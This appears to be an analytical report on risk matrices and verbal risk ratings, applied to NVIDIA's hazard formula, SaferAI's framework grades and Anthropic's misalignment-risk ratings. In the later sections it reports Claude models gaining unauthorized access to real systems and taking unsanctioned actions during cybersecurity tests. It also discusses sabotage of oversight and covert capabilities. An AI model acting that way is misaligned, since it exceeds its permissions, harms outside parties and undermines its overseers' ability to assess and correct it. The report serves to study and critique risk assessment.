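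People given the ordinary matrix could read it but struggled to reason with it, averaging 6.8 out of 8 on the basic questions and 7.6 out of 18 on the comparisons. People given only text averaged 7.2 on the comparisons. Only the logarithmic matrix beat text by a statistically significant margin, and its average was still low, at 7.75.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested different labels. Half of the designs numbered the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half numbered them 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers also varied whether the explanation of each level appeared in a separate key or directly on the axes. These are the average scores out of 18 on the comparison questions:

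| Labels | Explanation of levels | Ordinary matrix | Logarithmic matrix | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Every design with the steeper labels beat every design without them, averaging 10.4 versus 7.6. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could almost read off the steeper labels. Everyone had been told that each level was five times the one below, but people evidently needed the reminder in front of them while they worked.

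The grid itself mattered much less. With the steeper labels and a separate key, people who read plain text did slightly better than people who used either matrix. Even with the best design, participants got nearly four in ten comparisons wrong.

Most participants were members of the public with no experience of risk matrices, so engineers might do better, though perhaps not by much. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. Baybutt and Levine recommend logarithmic axes. Matrices with these axes produce fewer ranking errors in theory, but users may misjudge the distances between cells unless the labels show the factor separating them.

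Steeper labels could mislead readers about severity, which rose fivefold at each level in the experiment but does not in the real register. Writing "625" on the severity axis would give readers a ratio that nobody has measured. Sutherland and colleagues accept that such numbers could make a rough assessment look more exact than it is, but they consider vague language, such as "serious possibility", the greater danger. They are surely right about the likelihood axis, where the factor of five is real.

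Participants in the experiments also chose whether a city should lower a flood risk by one level of likelihood or one level of impact, at the same cost. They chose impact about 55% of the time, whichever format they saw. This slight preference is in the direction Wall would expect.

A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group that ran these experiments, reports further studies in which a matrix's colors affected people's choices. People preferred to move a risk from one color of cell to another, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. A contractor using the Department of Energy's matrix could make the same mistake by installing a weaker safeguard because it improves the rank. The leaflet advises against using colors to inform people rather than persuade them.

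### When raters disagree

These participants were all interpreting ratings that someone else had made. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied people who assign ratings, using hazards from public leisure activities and travel. Different assessors sometimes gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, which remained widely scattered even after a long period of reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in worldview and belief, along with social and psychological factors that assessors seldom state openly.

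Professionals in the same narrow field can disagree about risk. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* describes two studies at a large European airline. In the first, ten accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate. The second used software to weigh the judgment of 14 experienced pilots, and only four proved reliable enough to serve as experts. Ten investigators at one company are a small sample, but they had the advantage of rating events that had already happened.

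Two people can give different ratings because they disagree about the facts or because they apply the scale differently. Separately, a reader can misunderstand the likelihood word even when everyone appears to agree. The following examples use the Department of Energy's categories for a leak at a plant.

| What goes wrong | What each person has in mind | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| A reader misunderstands the word | The engineer means 1 in 500 a year, and the manager thinks of 1 in 5 | "Unlikely" for both |
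| Raters disagree about the facts | One engineer estimates 1 in 50 a year, and the other 1 in 5,000 | "Anticipated" and "unlikely" |
| Raters apply the scale differently | Both estimate 1 in 500 a year, but one of them rates the chance over 30 years, which is about 6% | "Anticipated" and "unlikely" |

The two pairs of engineers produce identical ratings, so a supervisor who sees only the words cannot tell whether a pair needs more data or a clearer instruction. Asking each engineer for a number and a unit of time would show which. Any study that collects only categories has the same limitation, because scattered ratings show that raters differ but not why.

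Numerical ranges help most when raters apply the scale differently, provided that the ranges come with a time period and a rule about which outcome to rate. "Below 1% a year" would have helped the engineer who was thinking of 30 years, but "below 1%" would not, because it gives no period. An accident investigator also couldn't tell from a range alone whether to rate the worst outcome or the most credible one.

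Probability ranges help some readers understand likelihood words correctly, and they work better next to the word than in a separate table. A company that describes a risk as "very low", as Anthropic has done for its models, could prevent some misreadings by printing a range each time, but the climate experiments suggest that many readers would still misunderstand it.

No scale can resolve disagreement about the facts. The teams at the ammonia plant still disagreed widely after they had adopted shared assumptions. Ranges can at least reveal such a disagreement, as they would have for Kent's Board, but wide ranges can also hide it. If one engineer estimates the chance of a leak at 1 in 150 a year and another at 1 in 9,000 a year, their estimates differ by a factor of 60, yet both would correctly call the leak "unlikely" and might never discover that they disagree.

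## NVIDIA's 1-to-64 score for AI hazards

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops AI models, has a formula that scores their hazards from 1 to 64. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe the formula as part of NVIDIA's existing risk framework, which the company could also apply to frontier models. They define these as general-purpose models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, and say NVIDIA was not developing any.

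The framework took effect in August 2025, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published a later version. But in March, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition with eight AI companies to advance open, "frontier-level" models. A model that only matched the best existing ones would still not count as a frontier model under the framework.

### Five judgments and one number

An assessor rates each hazard on five attributes and combines the ratings like this:

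Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The three factors are likelihood, severity and what NVIDIA calls observability. The table gives every value an assessor can choose and a safeguard that NVIDIA lists for each attribute.

| Attribute | Values | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 | Filters that block harmful prompts |
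| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 | Returning to an earlier version of the model |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 | Keeping a human involved in high-stakes decisions |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent faults 2 | Watermarks in AI-generated content |
| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 | Limiting the types of input a model can process |

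Higher numbers always mean more risk, so a hazard with a high "detectability" value is hard to detect. Suppose a chatbot has a medium probability of revealing a customer's private data. If the leak would be permanent, instantaneous, hard to detect and random, the score is 3 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2), or 36.

NVIDIA does not define any of these words. "Medium probability" has no numerical range and no unit of exposure, so it could refer to one conversation or a year of use by millions of people. "Rapid" could mean within a second or within a month. Small differences in interpretation can change the score substantially. If one assessor chooses 2 for frequency and 1 for everything else, the score is 8, while a colleague who rates every attribute one step higher gets 48.

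### Severity without size

The formula's largest gap is that it omits the size of the harm. Severity depends only on how long a harm lasts and how fast it begins, so an assessor cannot record how many people it affects or how badly. NVIDIA uses "localized" as a level of predictability, not size. Even if an assessor took it to mean that a harm stays in one place, the scale could not distinguish a harm to ten people from a harm to ten million.

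This produces some strange ties. A permanent harm that develops gradually has a severity of 2 + 0.5, and a transient harm that strikes instantly has a severity of 0.5 + 2. NVIDIA lists the erosion of democratic values through AI-driven content as a hazard. If that happened gradually and permanently, it would have the same severity rating as a chatbot suddenly displaying an insult for one second.

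The following comparison uses two hypothetical hazards. In the first, an AI system with a hidden fault slowly gains permanent control of the organizations that use it. In the second, a translation service often makes brief mistakes. The table treats mistakes in a single language as "localized", mistakes spread evenly across languages as "uniform", and mistakes with no pattern as "random".

| Hazard | Calculation | Score |
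|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: very low probability, permanent, gradual, latent, random | 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) | 10 |
| Translation mistakes: high probability, transient, rapid, hard to detect, localized | 4 × (0.5 + 1) × (1 + 0.5) | 9 |
| The same mistakes, but uniform | 4 × (0.5 + 1) × (1 + 1) | 12 |
| The same mistakes, but random | 4 × (0.5 + 1) × (1 + 2) | 18 |

The loss of control scores 10 whether it affects one small company or every government in the world. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year and would kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, yet translation mistakes that waste a few minutes of people's time score higher if they are uniform or random. Better category boundaries could reduce the rank reversals that Cox found in risk matrices, but they would not help here because the formula leaves out a quantity needed to calculate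 expected loss.

Likelihood also has little influence on the score. On the Department of Energy's scale, accidents in the top likelihood category are more than 10,000 times as frequent as those in the bottom one, but in NVIDIA's formula, moving from the lowest frequency rating to the highest only quadruples the score. Observability can also quadruple the score, so it matters as much as likelihood.

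Yet a hazard of very low probability can score at most 16, even if it is permanent, instantaneous, latent and random, so it always ranks below the random translation mistakes. The formula gives likelihood too little weight to reflect a ten-thousandfold difference in frequency. It also ignores the size of a harm, so a catastrophe's size cannot offset its low likelihood score.

### The example that scores 49

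Simkin and colleagues give one worked example, in which hostile prompts cause a model to produce disinformation. The hazard scores 49 without safeguards and 5 with three safeguards in place.

The table of values cannot produce a score of 49. The five attributes allow 324 combinations but only 36 different scores, the highest of which are 40, 48 and 64. The nearest calculation that gives 49 is 4 × 3.5 × 3.5, but a sum of 3.5 would require a value of 1.5, which is not in the table. A score of 5 is possible, for example as 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2).

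The drop to 5 is also hard to achieve with the safeguards in the example. Blocking toxic prompts lowers the frequency, limiting the rate of use slows the onset, and adding an invisible watermark makes the disinformation easier to detect. None of the three is supposed to change the duration or the predictability. Suppose the starting score was really 48, the nearest possible value. The three safeguards could then bring it down to exactly 5 only if the filter moved the frequency all the way from "high probability" to "very low probability". One way to get there is:

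- before the safeguards, 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48
- after the safeguards, 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5

That is a lot to expect of a prompt filter, and the example includes no evidence that one could do it. If the starting score was 64, these safeguards could not lower it below 6.25.

The example appears in a template, so the numbers may only be illustrations. But the template has no space for the five ratings behind each score, so a reviewer who saw scores of 49 and 5 in a real assessment could not tell which ratings had produced them. A description such as "high probability, permanent, hard to detect" looks less exact than a score of 49, but it contains more information and would give a colleague more to dispute.

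### Comparing a hazard with itself

Simkin and colleagues write that the exact size of a single score provides little insight because people perceive risk differently. They consider it far more valuable to compare risk levels across models and types of hazard, because engineers have to make trade-offs between them.

This defense works for some comparisons. If one hazard is worse than another on at least one attribute and no better on the rest, it always gets the higher score. Likewise, a hazard's score falls if a safeguard improves at least one rating and worsens none. The score doesn't measure the size of the harm, but that matters less here because the harm is usually about as large before and after the safeguard. However, the size of the drop means little, since the ratings are ordinal and their products depend on how NVIDIA numbered the levels, so a drop from 48 to 5 does not show that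 a company has removed 90% of the risk.

The score is much less reliable for comparing different types of hazard, which is the purpose NVIDIA emphasizes. A team choosing between reducing disinformation and reducing the risk of a chemical attack needs to know how much harm each could do, and the formula does not measure that.

The score is more useful for getting engineers to explain how a safeguard is supposed to help, because NVIDIA groups its safeguards by the attribute each is meant to change. For example, a team that proposes a watermark has to say that it improves detection, and a colleague could then point out that it does not prevent anyone from generating disinformation. But the lack of a measure of size is also a problem here. NVIDIA suggests releasing a risky model to a limited audience first, which would reduce the number of people it could harm. The formula does not count that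 reduction, so NVIDIA lists limited release as a way to slow the onset.

### The score does not decide who approves a model

Before calculating a hazard score, NVIDIA puts the whole model into one of five risk categories, from MR1 to MR5. The assessor rates the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the category. A system that recognizes objects in a shop would be MR1 if it only answered requests, but MR5 if it acted without the user's approval.

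| Category | Required oversight |
|---|---|
| MR1 and MR2 | Engineers document the evaluation results |
| MR3 | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| MR4 | A detailed risk assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
| MR5 | A detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee |

This stage is better designed than the hazard score. It takes the highest rating instead of multiplying the ratings, so two reassuring features of a model cannot offset one very worrying one. All frontier models are MR5, however unlikely their developers think an accident is, so an optimistic estimate cannot reduce the oversight. The Department of Energy's rules on safeguards likewise don't depend on an estimate of likelihood.

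Ordinary safeguards cannot lower the category either. Software that helps a vehicle perceive its surroundings stays in MR3 even if it works perfectly. A team can move a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under well-defined conditions and then technically restricting its use to those conditions. That would remove the need for the committee's approval, but it requires a real change to how people can use the model, which a more lenient reading of "medium probability" does not. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple method has known reliability problems, but they consider it a better guide to risk than the computing power used in training.

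### SaferAI's assessment

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers on behalf of SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. NVIDIA scored 16% overall. The median was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The grades cover only what the frameworks describe, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

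NVIDIA scored 0% on whether it has a precisely defined method of risk modeling, which means tracing the steps by which an AI system could lead to harm. Seven of the other eleven developers also scored 0%, and Meta scored highest, at 50%. Stelling and colleagues object that NVIDIA doesn't explain how assessors arrive at the ratings for frequency, duration and the other attributes. This problem is separate from the missing measure of size. Even a perfect formula would need a method for choosing its inputs, such as the fault trees and failure rates that engineers use at chemical plants.

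NVIDIA scored 50% on another criterion, prioritizing severe and probable risks. Stelling and colleagues are too generous in praising the company for breaking severity into parts and adding observability, because none of the parts measures how much harm a hazard would do. They also list a "robust risk modeling methodology" among NVIDIA's strengths and "lacking risk modeling" among its weaknesses, and the detailed grades support the second description.

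Stelling and colleagues also found no maximum acceptable score in the framework. An assessor can report that a hazard scores 5 after safeguards, but the framework doesn't specify whether 5 is low enough. They note that NVIDIA could easily set a limit, though they would prefer one based on concrete outcomes, such as a given chance of a given number of deaths. They are right to prefer this, because with a score limit of 10, the gradual loss of control would be acceptable at any scale, while the uniform translation mistakes would not.

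Other developers, by contrast, define severe harm but not the probability of it they would accept. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI left this probability unclear, although it counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. None of the twelve frameworks defined acceptable risk by combining a numerical probability with a numerical severity.

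Some of the same caution applies to SaferAI's percentages as to NVIDIA's scores. The graders chose from seven levels between 0% and 100%, such as 25% for "partially addressed", and then took weighted averages. These levels are ordinal, and the weights reflect the graders' views of what matters. The criterion on a defined method makes up only 2.8% of the total, so matching Meta on it would have raised NVIDIA's overall score by 1.4 points. The published reasons for each grade are more informative than the gap between 16% and 18%.

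### Cohere keeps likelihood and severity apart

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, scored lowest overall but highest, at 75%, for prioritizing severe and probable risks. Its framework includes a table that rates four possible harms in words and gives no combined score. Cohere (2025) calls the ratings illustrative.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory summaries of job applicants' résumés | High | High |
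| Insecure code | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Low | Very high |
| Code for malicious software | Low | High to very high |

Cohere's table avoids the worst problem with NVIDIA's formula. Its severity ratings are based on what would happen to the victims, such as losing a job opportunity or suffering extreme physical and psychological harm. Because Cohere keeps likelihood and severity separate, a reader can see that a harm is both unlikely and very severe. Assessors can also express uncertainty by giving a range, such as "medium to high".

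The likelihood ratings are weaker. They have no numerical ranges or time periods, and the reasons given for them are inconsistent. Cohere rates discrimination as highly likely because there is a large body of research on it, but the amount of research on a harm is not evidence of how often it happens. Cohere rates the two malicious uses as unlikely because businesses typically control how their employees use company systems. Those two ratings account for safeguards, but the discrimination rating does not appear to, so the table seems to mix likelihoods with and without mitigation.

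Cohere does at least say that its ratings apply to business customers, and it warns that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. The table also covers only familiar kinds of harm. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere focuses on risks that are known, measurable or observable today, and that it declined to assess nuclear weapons or self-replicating AI because it considered research on their likelihood too immature. Cohere thereby avoids giving poorly supported ratings, but its customers get no likelihood judgment, even a tentative one, for the most severe harms.

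## Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" misalignment risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes judgments about the likelihood of severe harms that have never happened. Cohere declined to do this. Anthropic's main judgment concerns catastrophic misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system's own unintended aims or behavior contribute to catastrophic harm. Anthropic rates this risk in words, which have changed as its models have become more capable.

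| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased internal model | Low |

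Anthropic's safety policy would require the company, once its models became capable enough, to argue that it had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a trial of such an argument for Claude Opus 4, and it gave the first rating, "very low". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it a risk report because it described the existing risk without claiming that the risk met any predetermined level, so a loose phrase like "very low" was suitable.

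The ratings soon had a harder job. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February covers four risks:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

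With these ratings in mind, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed a societal cost-benefit test. Weighing a risk against a benefit requires a rough idea of how large the risk is, but these phrases don't even clearly rank the risks. Automated research might rank below sabotage because its risk is negligible, or Anthropic might have left out the qualifier. Just below the table, Anthropic describes the risks from all four threats as "low", which is also the highest of the four individual ratings.

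The words "substantial uncertainty" in the last rating refer to strength of knowledge, or how good the evidence is for a likelihood judgment. The other three ratings include no such statement, so readers of the table cannot tell how well the evidence supports them.

### What "very low" means

Anthropic gives no probability, numerical range or time period for "very low" in the February report's summary, table of ratings or description of the sabotage threat, or in the April update's introduction, overview or methodology. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a verbal explanation from the pilot in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the pilot, "very low but not negligible" meant that the models did not pose "a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", but "significant" is also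 undefined.

In the February and April documents, Anthropic does quantify the harm. It says the sabotage that concerns it most includes, for example, actions that would raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by at least 50%. This is a proportional increase, so the added risk also depends on how likely the catastrophe already was and how likely the sabotage is.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% without sabotage and 3% with successful sabotage. If the chance of successful sabotage is 1 in 1,000, it adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of catastrophe (0.001 × 0.01). If the chance is 1 in 20, it adds 1 in 2,000, fifty times as much. A reader could reasonably call either chance "very low", especially since readers in the climate experiments took "very unlikely" to mean far more than 5%. Whether a cost-benefit test passes could depend on which figure is used.

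Anthropic came closer to a definition in February, when it gave two examples. It would consider this kind of harm "very unlikely" if models could not reliably perform complex technical tasks and were used only with heavy human involvement. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These examples are useful because readers can judge which one the company's current practice more closely resembles. In April, however, Anthropic changed "highly plausible" to "higher", which left the scale with an example at the bottom but none at the top.

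The February report also promised to assess both the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk that the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10%. The summary table has a single rating for each threat and does not specify which of the two risks it describes.

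### Very low, but higher than before

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of customers in April. Anthropic considered the model its best-aligned release so far, yet rated its risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both judgments can be true because a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds, and Anthropic assessed those two steps separately. Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models and worked more autonomously. If a new model were, for example, half as likely to attempt something harmful but four times as likely to succeed, the risk would double.

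The rating stayed at "very low" while the risk went up, which is a case of range compression. Anthropic added a comparison to make up for this, but it shows only the direction of the change, not its size. The risk could have risen by a tenth or tenfold. Because "very low" has no upper boundary, Anthropic could have used the same phrase for any number of increasingly risky models.

The February and April ratings are also hard to compare because Anthropic changed what it was rating. In February, the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In April, Anthropic narrowed the threat by excluding "honest mistakes", but also widened it by replacing "catastrophic" outcomes with "significantly harmful" ones.

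Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, dated June 9, left the rating unchanged at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The two models share the same underlying network, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. Because of that release, Anthropic also assessed the risks that a model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. It had left these risks out in April because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 did not significantly increase either risk compared with Claude Opus 4.8, previously its most capable model on general release.

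Such a rating is also easy to misprint. Until June 25, the system card's executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the detailed assessment gave it as "very low". Both words were plausible, and someone who read only the summary had no numerical range that might have exposed the mistake. Anthropic then corrected the summary and recorded the change in the card's changelog, though "low" became the official rating seven weeks later.

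### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration connected a cybersecurity test environment to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access for those tests.

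Anthropic disclosed the first group on July 30, and the institute published its report on August 4. On August 14, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures. Yet the August report also said that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

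Anthropic can reasonably raise a rating without changing the argument behind it. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 0.1% if Anthropic's arguments are sound and 5% if they are flawed. If there is a 2% chance that they are flawed, the overall chance of harm is about 0.2%. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 20%, the overall chance of harm rises to about 1.1%, even though the arguments, taken at face value, still support 0.1%.

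The incidents were new evidence about Anthropic's oversight, because the company had found its own incidents only in a later review. The Next Web nonetheless described the rating change as a response to uncertainty, "not new evidence". Anthropic was still analyzing what had happened on August 31, so it changed the rating before finishing that work. This was sensible, since waiting would have left in place a rating that Anthropic had become less confident in.

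The new rating is less informative than it could have been. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons "low" and noted the uncertainty separately. In August, it raised the misalignment rating itself because of uncertainty. Someone who sees only "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic has found a greater danger or become less sure of its methods.

### How the August report divides the risk

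Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more detailed argument than the earlier assessments. It defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior that remains after safeguards, so the rating now describes an expected loss. Anthropic calls this remaining harm "unmitigated", whereas at a nuclear facility the word describes an accident analyzed without its safeguards.

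Anthropic divides the total into three parts:

- harm from misalignment that arises by accident and acts through one of eight listed pathways, such as undermining safety research or tampering with the training data of future models
- harm from accidental misalignment that acts through some other pathway
- harm from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately

It then divides the first part among three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors:

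Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm remaining after safeguards

The next table restates Anthropic's claims as ratings of these factors. For example, if Anthropic is "likely" to mitigate a harm, the share remaining is rated low.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has reason to think it exists | High | Low | Low |
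| Unknown, severe and pervasive: it would appear in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent: it would appear only in conditions that tests could miss | Included in the next column | Low | Low |

"Severe" here means that the misalignment could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

### What is "low" times "somewhat low"?

Multiplying the words in a row gives no definite result, because the words form an ordinal scale. Suppose, for simplicity, that two readers treat every word as a percentage, with harm as a percentage of the worst possible outcome. They agree that "very low" means 1% but assign different percentages to the other words.

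| | Low | Somewhat low | Low × somewhat low | Compared with "very low" (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 10% | 40% | 4% | Four times as high |
| Second reader | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | Less than half |

Both readers keep the words in the right order, but they disagree about whether the product is above or below "very low". They can conclude only that the product is no higher than "low", because multiplying a quantity by a share can't increase it.

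The row for pervasive misalignment has a bigger problem because, like NVIDIA's formula, it leaves out the size of the harm. This kind of misalignment could therefore account for most of the total risk even at a very low probability.

The total risk cannot be smaller than any of its parts, and Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the total must therefore be at least "low". If so, the arguments could not support "very low" overall, although Anthropic thought they probably did. Anthropic may have used "low" loosely in that claim, as it did in February when it described four differently rated risks as low. Without definitions, nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic contradicted itself or only chose its words carelessly.

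Combining evidence raises a different problem. Anthropic gives four arguments for its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely":

| Source of the argument | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
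| The assessment of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each "unlikely" argument alone would reduce the probability to 10%, and each "somewhat unlikely" argument to 30%. If the arguments are independent, together they reduce the probability to about 0.2%. If they all draw on the same evidence, they reduce it only to about 10%, which makes "very unlikely" a doubtful description, though it would be a fair one for 0.2%.

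### What the division contributes

Mowshowitz calls the division into parts and factors an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition and does not provide the values. The same is true of the formula for the chemical reactor, though engineers can at least test the relief valve. Dividing the risk still gives critics something more specific to dispute than a single "low" rating.

It shows, for instance, how much depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess its models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The claim is therefore like the pipe shared by two safeguards at the chemical plant.

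A calculation shows why this matters for pervasive misalignment. Suppose that there is a 95% chance that the first claim is true.

| | First claim true (95%) | First claim false (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pervasive misalignment | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share of harm remaining after safeguards | 20% | 90% |

The overall probability of pervasive misalignment is about 0.35%, mostly from the right-hand column. So if such misalignment exists, the first claim is probably false, and on average about 71% of the harm would remain. An analyst who used the 20% figure because the claim was probably true would greatly underestimate the risk.

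Mowshowitz makes this objection without using numbers. Anthropic considers itself "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, but Mowshowitz replies that such misalignment would exist only if the company had failed to detect it, which would make mitigation unlikely. Mowshowitz could make this strong objection only because Anthropic had rated the probability of such misalignment separately from the likelihood of mitigating its harm.

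Mowshowitz also doubts that the eight pathways are enough. Anthropic chose them and then explained how it deals with each one, but its success with threats it has thought of is weak evidence about threats it hasn't. Here too, the division helps because it counts unlisted pathways as a separate part of the total, even though Anthropic has little basis for rating them.

### Agreeing with a rating and finding it well supported

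METR has reviewed Anthropic's misalignment risk ratings three times. It agreed with the level each time, but also found weaknesses in Anthropic's argument for that level.

| Review | Rating | METR on the level | METR on the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Doubted some of the arguments and evidence |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Found several supporting claims weak |
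| October 2026 | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |

A reviewer can agree with a risk rating and still find fault with the assessment behind it, just as a doctor may agree that a patient is probably healthy but think a colleague ordered the wrong tests. How much weight the doctor's agreement deserves then depends on the doctor's own reasons for it.

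METR's reasons changed over time. In March, METR (2026) covered two versions of a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR based its agreement partly on the fact that the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. But in August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system during a test in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This discovery shows that the lack of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed, but it does not prove the March rating wrong, because the break-in was not a catastrophe and did not happen in ordinary use.

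In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the "low" rating on METR's behalf, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

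This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because the same "low" rating can describe risks that are low for different reasons. A risk kept low by safeguards may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but one that is low because models are not yet capable enough may not. Measuring capabilities is also becoming harder. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

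METR was more critical of the ratings for automated research, which concern AI that could dangerously speed up technical progress. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this risk. METR reviewed the original text and then changes it expected Anthropic to publish.

In the updated review, METR judged each claim on three separate questions: whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR could use evidence from other sources to answer the third question, so it could agree with a claim that the report supported poorly. Readers would benefit if Anthropic also separated these questions in its ratings.

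METR had access to much more information for its next review of this risk, including extensive data that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgments can be right, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low, but a reader who saw only the rating would not have learned that the models might have crossed the threshold.

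## Attempts to attach probabilities to AI risk categories

Anthropic does not state what probability a "low" rating represents. Two research groups have tried to put numbers on AI risks more generally. One asked 272 experts for percentages, and the other built a method that sorts possible AI accidents into numerical bands of likelihood and severity. Calculating with the results reveals problems that would have been hard to see if the risks were described only in words.

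### Asking 272 experts for percentages

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, including fraud, environmental harm and AI that pursues its own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

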